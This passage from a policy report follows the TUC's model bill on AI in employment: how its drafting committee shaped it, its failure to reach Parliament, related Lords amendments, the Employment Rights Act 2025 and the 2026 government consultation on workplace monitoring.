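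The explanatory notes give sources for many provisions, mostly published laws and reports. For instance, the register draws on an EU directive on platform work, and the right to disconnect draws on a text by the think tank Autonomy. The notes also cite two institutes on the committee's final list. The risk assessment builds on proposals by the Institute for the Future of Work, among others, and the definition of synthetic data comes from the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute. The barristers could have used this published work even if neither institute had sat on the committee.

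The bill uses a definition of AI that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, updated on 29 November 2023, six days after the committee's second meeting. The barristers must have made this revision after that. They explained in the notes that they wanted the most recent definition and that the EU's institutions had agreed to use it. A committee member may have pointed it out to them, but the OECD's update and the EU's agreement are enough to explain the change.

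The changes between the earlier proposals and the bill were larger, and several favoured employers. In May 2023 Whitley, following the manifesto, had proposed requiring employers to carry out equality audits and publish their data protection impact assessments. The TUC's bill requires a risk assessment that covers equality, but employers need only share it with staff, and the full discrimination audit is voluntary. Whitley also wanted a right to human contact when an employer was making a high-risk decision. The TUC's bill does not include that right, but makes the loss of human connection a subject for consultation.

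techUK and the CIPD may have prompted these changes after reading a draft, or the barristers may have made them before anyone on the committee saw the text, since they had already prepared a version for the first meeting.

The committee's membership probably affected clause 42, which lists the bodies that the Equality and Human Rights Commission must consult when it writes guidance on discrimination. The manifesto had a similar list, which included the CBI but not the CIPD or the British Computer Society. Those two bodies joined the committee, and both are in the bill's list. They may have asked to be included, or the barristers may have thought of them because they were already taking part.

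The TUC described the project as "genuinely collaborative". Members apparently saw the whole text three times, more than many consultations offer, and the barristers revised it after each meeting. Some members later praised the result in public. It is therefore reasonable to believe the taskforce listened to them. But the TUC kept control of the policy, and the evidence that members' comments changed the bill comes mainly from the TUC.

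The TUC may have had good reasons for keeping the comments private. A trade body can be more candid about a union's bill if its members will not read every suggestion it makes. Even the published text has "Strictly Confidential" at the top of each page. The TUC could still publish the first draft from September 2023 without revealing who asked for each change. Readers could then compare it with the final text and see what changed once the committee became involved.

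## The attempt to turn the draft into law, 2024 to 2026

Only an MP or a peer can introduce a bill, so after publishing its draft the TUC needed one to take it through Parliament. The bill would have to pass every stage in both Houses. Bills that ministers adopt normally get the time they need, but a private member's bill has to compete for a small number of Fridays in each session of the Commons. Twenty backbenchers win priority for those Fridays in a ballot, and even their bills can fail if opponents keep talking until time runs out.

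The TUC bill was badly suited to this route because it was long, created several new tribunal claims and gave regulators new duties. A supporter could instead propose parts of it as amendments to a government bill on a related subject. The amendments would not need separate parliamentary time, but they would still need a majority.

No MP or peer appears to have introduced the TUC bill. In August 2025, Cantwell-Corn's policy paper for the TUC, *Building a pro-worker AI innovation strategy*, still called it a "model" bill, and in July 2026 the TUC was still asking ministers to legislate for its provisions.

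On 21 May 2024 the law firm Linklaters pointed out that the bill had no government backing and that ministers had no current plans to legislate on AI. But it thought the bill "could prove influential" as a ready-made framework, especially if Labour won the election expected that year. Linklaters also noted that one of the bill's penalties was mild compared with the EU AI Act's. An employer that broke the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work could be fined €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, while under the TUC bill it would pay whatever compensation a tribunal thought fair.

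### Labour's promise and the Employment Rights Bill

Labour won the general election in July 2024. Its programme of employment reform, the Plan to Make Work Pay, promised that employers would have to consult and negotiate with trade unions, "with a view to agreement", before introducing surveillance technologies. Where there was no union, they would have to do this with elected staff representatives.

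Clause 39 of the TUC bill has a similar aim, but this is weak evidence that Labour took the idea from the taskforce, because redundancy law, which the TUC used as its model, already worked that way. Labour's promise was also about surveillance with or without AI, and it did not mention risk assessments or a right to have a person reconsider a decision.

A general AI law might have given the TUC another chance to get its proposals into law. But the gap Labour had promised to fill was in the regulation of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman noted in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) that the new government had not yet done so.

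That left the Employment Rights Bill, which ministers introduced in October 2024 without any rules on AI. In the House of Lords on 21 July 2025, Clement-Jones repeated his June proposal for a duty to assess AI risks. According to Parallel Parliament's *Employment Rights Bill Debate*, he cited the TUC bill as a precedent for risk assessments, consultation before a system comes into use, and human review of high-risk decisions. He also cited the Institute for the Future of Work, which wanted a separate law on algorithms.

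Clement-Jones seems to have used the TUC bill more to support his argument than as a source of wording. He described his July amendment as similar to the June one, which resembled the TUC's scheme for risk assessments but worded the consultation part differently.

The minister had replied in June that the government would work with unions, employers and experts, and would consult on the proposals in the Plan "in due course". Clement-Jones told the Lords in July that he had brought the amendment back because that answer was too vague. He wanted to know whom ministers would consult, when, and whether legislation would follow.

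Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, supported him and proposed nine amendments of his own, which did not come from the TUC bill either. Holmes said he had taken many of the principles in one amendment from the previous government's 2023 white paper, and most of another, on appointing an "AI responsible officer" in each organisation, from his own private member's bill. The TUC's barristers had also used the white paper's principles, so the first of these amendments overlaps with the TUC bill.

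Holmes complained that ministers had rejected a general AI law in favour of rules for each field, but then kept telling peers that whichever bill they were debating was not the place for AI. He also argued that nobody regulated recruitment as such. Applicants who missed a shortlist might not know that software had been involved, and if they found out, they would have no regulator to complain to. The TUC bill's rights for rejected applicants would have dealt with part of this problem.

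Neither peer's proposals became law. The Employment Rights Act 2025 (ERA) received royal assent on 18 December 2025 with no specific rules on AI at work. *Workplace surveillance technologies*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke, lists the promised surveillance measures as "Not part of the ERA".

The Act may still affect how employers use AI. It helps unions win recognition, after which they can negotiate over technology if the employer is willing. But an employer forced by law to recognise a union is still only required to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. The Act also cuts the qualifying period for ordinary unfair dismissal claims to six months. The TUC bill would have protected employees from the start of a job if their dismissal resulted from unfair reliance on AI.

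### The TUC's wider AI policy

In its August 2025 strategy, the TUC kept the bill but made it one part of a larger programme. The strategy also covers publicly funded research, public services, the sharing of gains from AI, and support for workers whose jobs change. It includes demands that the taskforce had left out or never considered, such as more investment in training, higher taxes on wealth, and elected workers in a third of board seats at companies with more than 250 staff.

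Cantwell-Corn picked out the bill's provisions on impact assessments, human oversight with a means of redress, and workers' access to data. The list was not meant to be complete, but it left out the separate duty to consult unions, which came first in the TUC's list of new rights in 2024. The strategy puts more weight on collective bargaining and asks the government to add new technology to the subjects that recognised unions can bargain over. It also says workers and unions should take part in regulatory sandboxes, which the bill did not require.

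Cantwell-Corn supported the case for involving staff with an example from the Legal Aid Agency, which pays lawyers for publicly funded work. In 2016 the agency brought in a system to automate the assessment of barristers' claims, without consulting the caseworkers who had been doing the work. The system got 19 per cent of claims wrong, compared with 3 per cent for the caseworkers, and a union representative was central to identifying the problem. The staff evidently knew things about the work that the agency needed, though consulting them might not have prevented the errors.

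In July 2026 the TUC told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, in *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, that the government should "legislate to implement the provisions" of the bill. It cited a University of Oxford study of Uber, which introduced algorithmic pricing in 2023. Drivers' hourly income before costs fell from over £22 to just over £19, while Uber's commission rose from roughly 25 to 29 per cent. The bill would let drivers who count as workers ask for an explanation of how such a system set their pay, but it would not cap the commission.

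Other evidence in the submission was out of date. The TUC argued that the promised productivity gains had not appeared and cited a study in which experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they used AI. The study tested tools from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to the systems that employers were buying in mid-2026.

The TUC's member unions kept raising the subject at Congress. The 2025 agenda combined proposals from Community, Usdaw and Aegis into a single motion on AI and the future of work. In 2026 delegates unanimously passed another combined motion, on AI at work and "a just transition through worker voice", as CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU Tech / UTAW* (2026) reported. The CWU had submitted its own motion, published by the TUC, complaining that government policy "has failed to keep pace" with the use of AI in workplaces. It also moved the only motion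 on AI at that year's Labour Party conference.

Meanwhile, the TUC was preparing unions to act without a new law. According to the TUC's *General Council Report 2026* (2026), it worked with hundreds of representatives, officers and senior leaders, held a forum on collective bargaining over AI, and ran a pilot with nine education unions.

### The consultation on workplace monitoring

The government opened the promised consultation on 8 July 2026, 13 months after the minister's answer to Clement-Jones, and closed it on 30 September. The law firm Littler called it "the first significant step" towards meeting Labour's commitments on surveillance and discriminatory algorithms.

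The UK government's consultation paper *Make Work Pay* (2026) covers digital tools that employers use to collect or analyse information about workers, or to make decisions based on it. It considers three measures: a statutory code of practice, a legal duty to consult and negotiate, and non-statutory guidance. Ministers said they had no settled preference and might combine the measures. They also said doing nothing would be "a legitimate outcome" if the evidence did not show a clear problem. But only the legal duty would fulfil the promise in the Plan to Make Work Pay, because neither a code nor guidance could compel an employer to consult.

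The paper gives the example of an employer that installs software to log keystrokes without properly explaining why, and later relies on the data to dismiss someone. Under a statutory code, the dismissed employee would first have to win a claim for unfair dismissal or discrimination. If the tribunal then found that the employer had unreasonably ignored the code, it could increase the compensation by up to 25 per cent, for example from £10,000 to £12,500. A monitored colleague who kept their job would get nothing from the code unless they had some other claim. Guidance would add no remedy, but a duty to consult would let a tribunal act on the failure to consult itself, even if nobody had lost a job.

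The TUC bill would apply only if the employer had used AI, not if a manager had simply read the log. If an AI system had turned the keystrokes into a productivity score, and the score had supported the dismissal, the employer would have had to assess the system and consult staff and their representatives at least a month before using it. The employee could ask for an explanation and for a person to reconsider the decision, and might have a claim for automatically unfair dismissal.

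| | TUC bill | Statutory code | Duty to consult and negotiate | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | AI that takes or supports high-risk decisions | Monitoring tools, with or without AI | Monitoring tools, with or without AI | Monitoring tools, with or without AI |
| Consultation | Compulsory before use and every 12 months | Encouraged | Compulsory, with details undecided | Encouraged |
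| New right to an explanation or human reconsideration | Yes | No | No | No |
| Consequence of ignoring the rules | Tribunal claims for many breaches | Up to 25 per cent more compensation if the worker wins another claim | Tribunal claim, with remedies undecided | None |
| New Act needed | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The government's definition includes monitoring without AI, which the TUC's does not, but it leaves out some systems that the bill would cover. Shift-setting software that uses no data about individual staff, for example, would come under the bill but probably not under the government's measures. The consultation paper also has little on recruitment. Its examples of automated decisions include promotion, discipline and dismissal but not hiring, so the gap that Holmes described would probably remain.

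Data protection law already requires safeguards, including a right to ask for human intervention, when an employer makes a significant decision solely by automated means. The UK government accepts that in algorithmic management, a manager usually makes the decision using recommendations from software. The TUC bill would cover those decisions too, which is probably the most important protection it would add for individual workers.

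Ministers asked what should happen if representatives still objected at the end of the consultation process. One suggested answer was that the employer should not proceed without agreement "in specified high-risk cases". This would go further than the TUC bill, which would always let the employer go ahead.

The consultation paper also contains a serious objection to the design of the TUC's duty. Redundancy consultation deals with a single event, whereas employers often introduce software through pilots, updates and new features. It may therefore be unclear when they have to consult. A narrow definition might also encourage employers to stay just outside it. The annual consultation in clause 39 would partly address these problems, but staff might wait nearly a year to discuss an important update. A duty to consult on every change would be expensive, particularly for small firms.

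The evidence that ministers want may be hard to produce. They cited a 2025 survey of managers in which one in three organisations monitored employees' digital activity, compared with one in five employers in 2023 research. But they acknowledged that estimates of monitoring ranged from 20 to 85 per cent. Workers cannot report monitoring they do not know about, a problem the TUC had also met in its 2020 survey. If ministers treat limited evidence as a reason not to act, secrecy about monitoring could help prevent rules against it.

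Cantwell-Corn and Isabella Rhodes wrote the TUC's reply, *Make Work Pay*, dated 28 September 2026. It welcomed the consultation and began by quoting Labour's promise, including the words "At a minimum", which ministers had left out of their summary. The TUC argued that employers were introducing monitoring without the negotiation needed to use it fairly and effectively. It cited a 2020 survey of 7,500 Prospect members, more than 70 per cent of whom had "no confidence" in how their employers involved them in decisions about technology. The survey is useful evidence of distrust, but it is six years old and covers only one union's members.

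The government had promised to publish a response after analysing the replies. In the Compliance Week article *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools*, published on 3 December 2026, Hodge (2026) described the government as still considering the matter.

### What became of the taskforce

The taskforce seems to have stopped work when the TUC published the bill. The TUC's account of the drafting lists no later meetings, and the TUC issued its 2025 strategy and 2026 submissions in its own name.

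The bill lost two potential sponsors in the Commons at the July 2024 election, when Mick Whitley did not stand and Chris Stephens lost his seat. Of the other two MPs on the advisory committee, David Davis was re-elected and Darren Jones joined the government that month as Chief Secretary to the Treasury. That post is concerned with public spending rather than employment law, and as a minister Jones could not introduce a private member's bill. Justin Madders, whom the CIPD had met through the project, became employment rights minister, but Kate Dearden held that post by the time of the monitoring consultation.

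Mary Towers, the taskforce's deputy chair, left the TUC in May 2025, according to the TUC. By August, Cantwell-Corn was the TUC's policy lead on technology and AI, at first part-time while still working for Connected by Data. In *Adam's leaving blog*, Cantwell-Corn announced a full-time move to the TUC in 2026. Connected by Data had sat on the advisory committee, so Cantwell-Corn already knew the bill.
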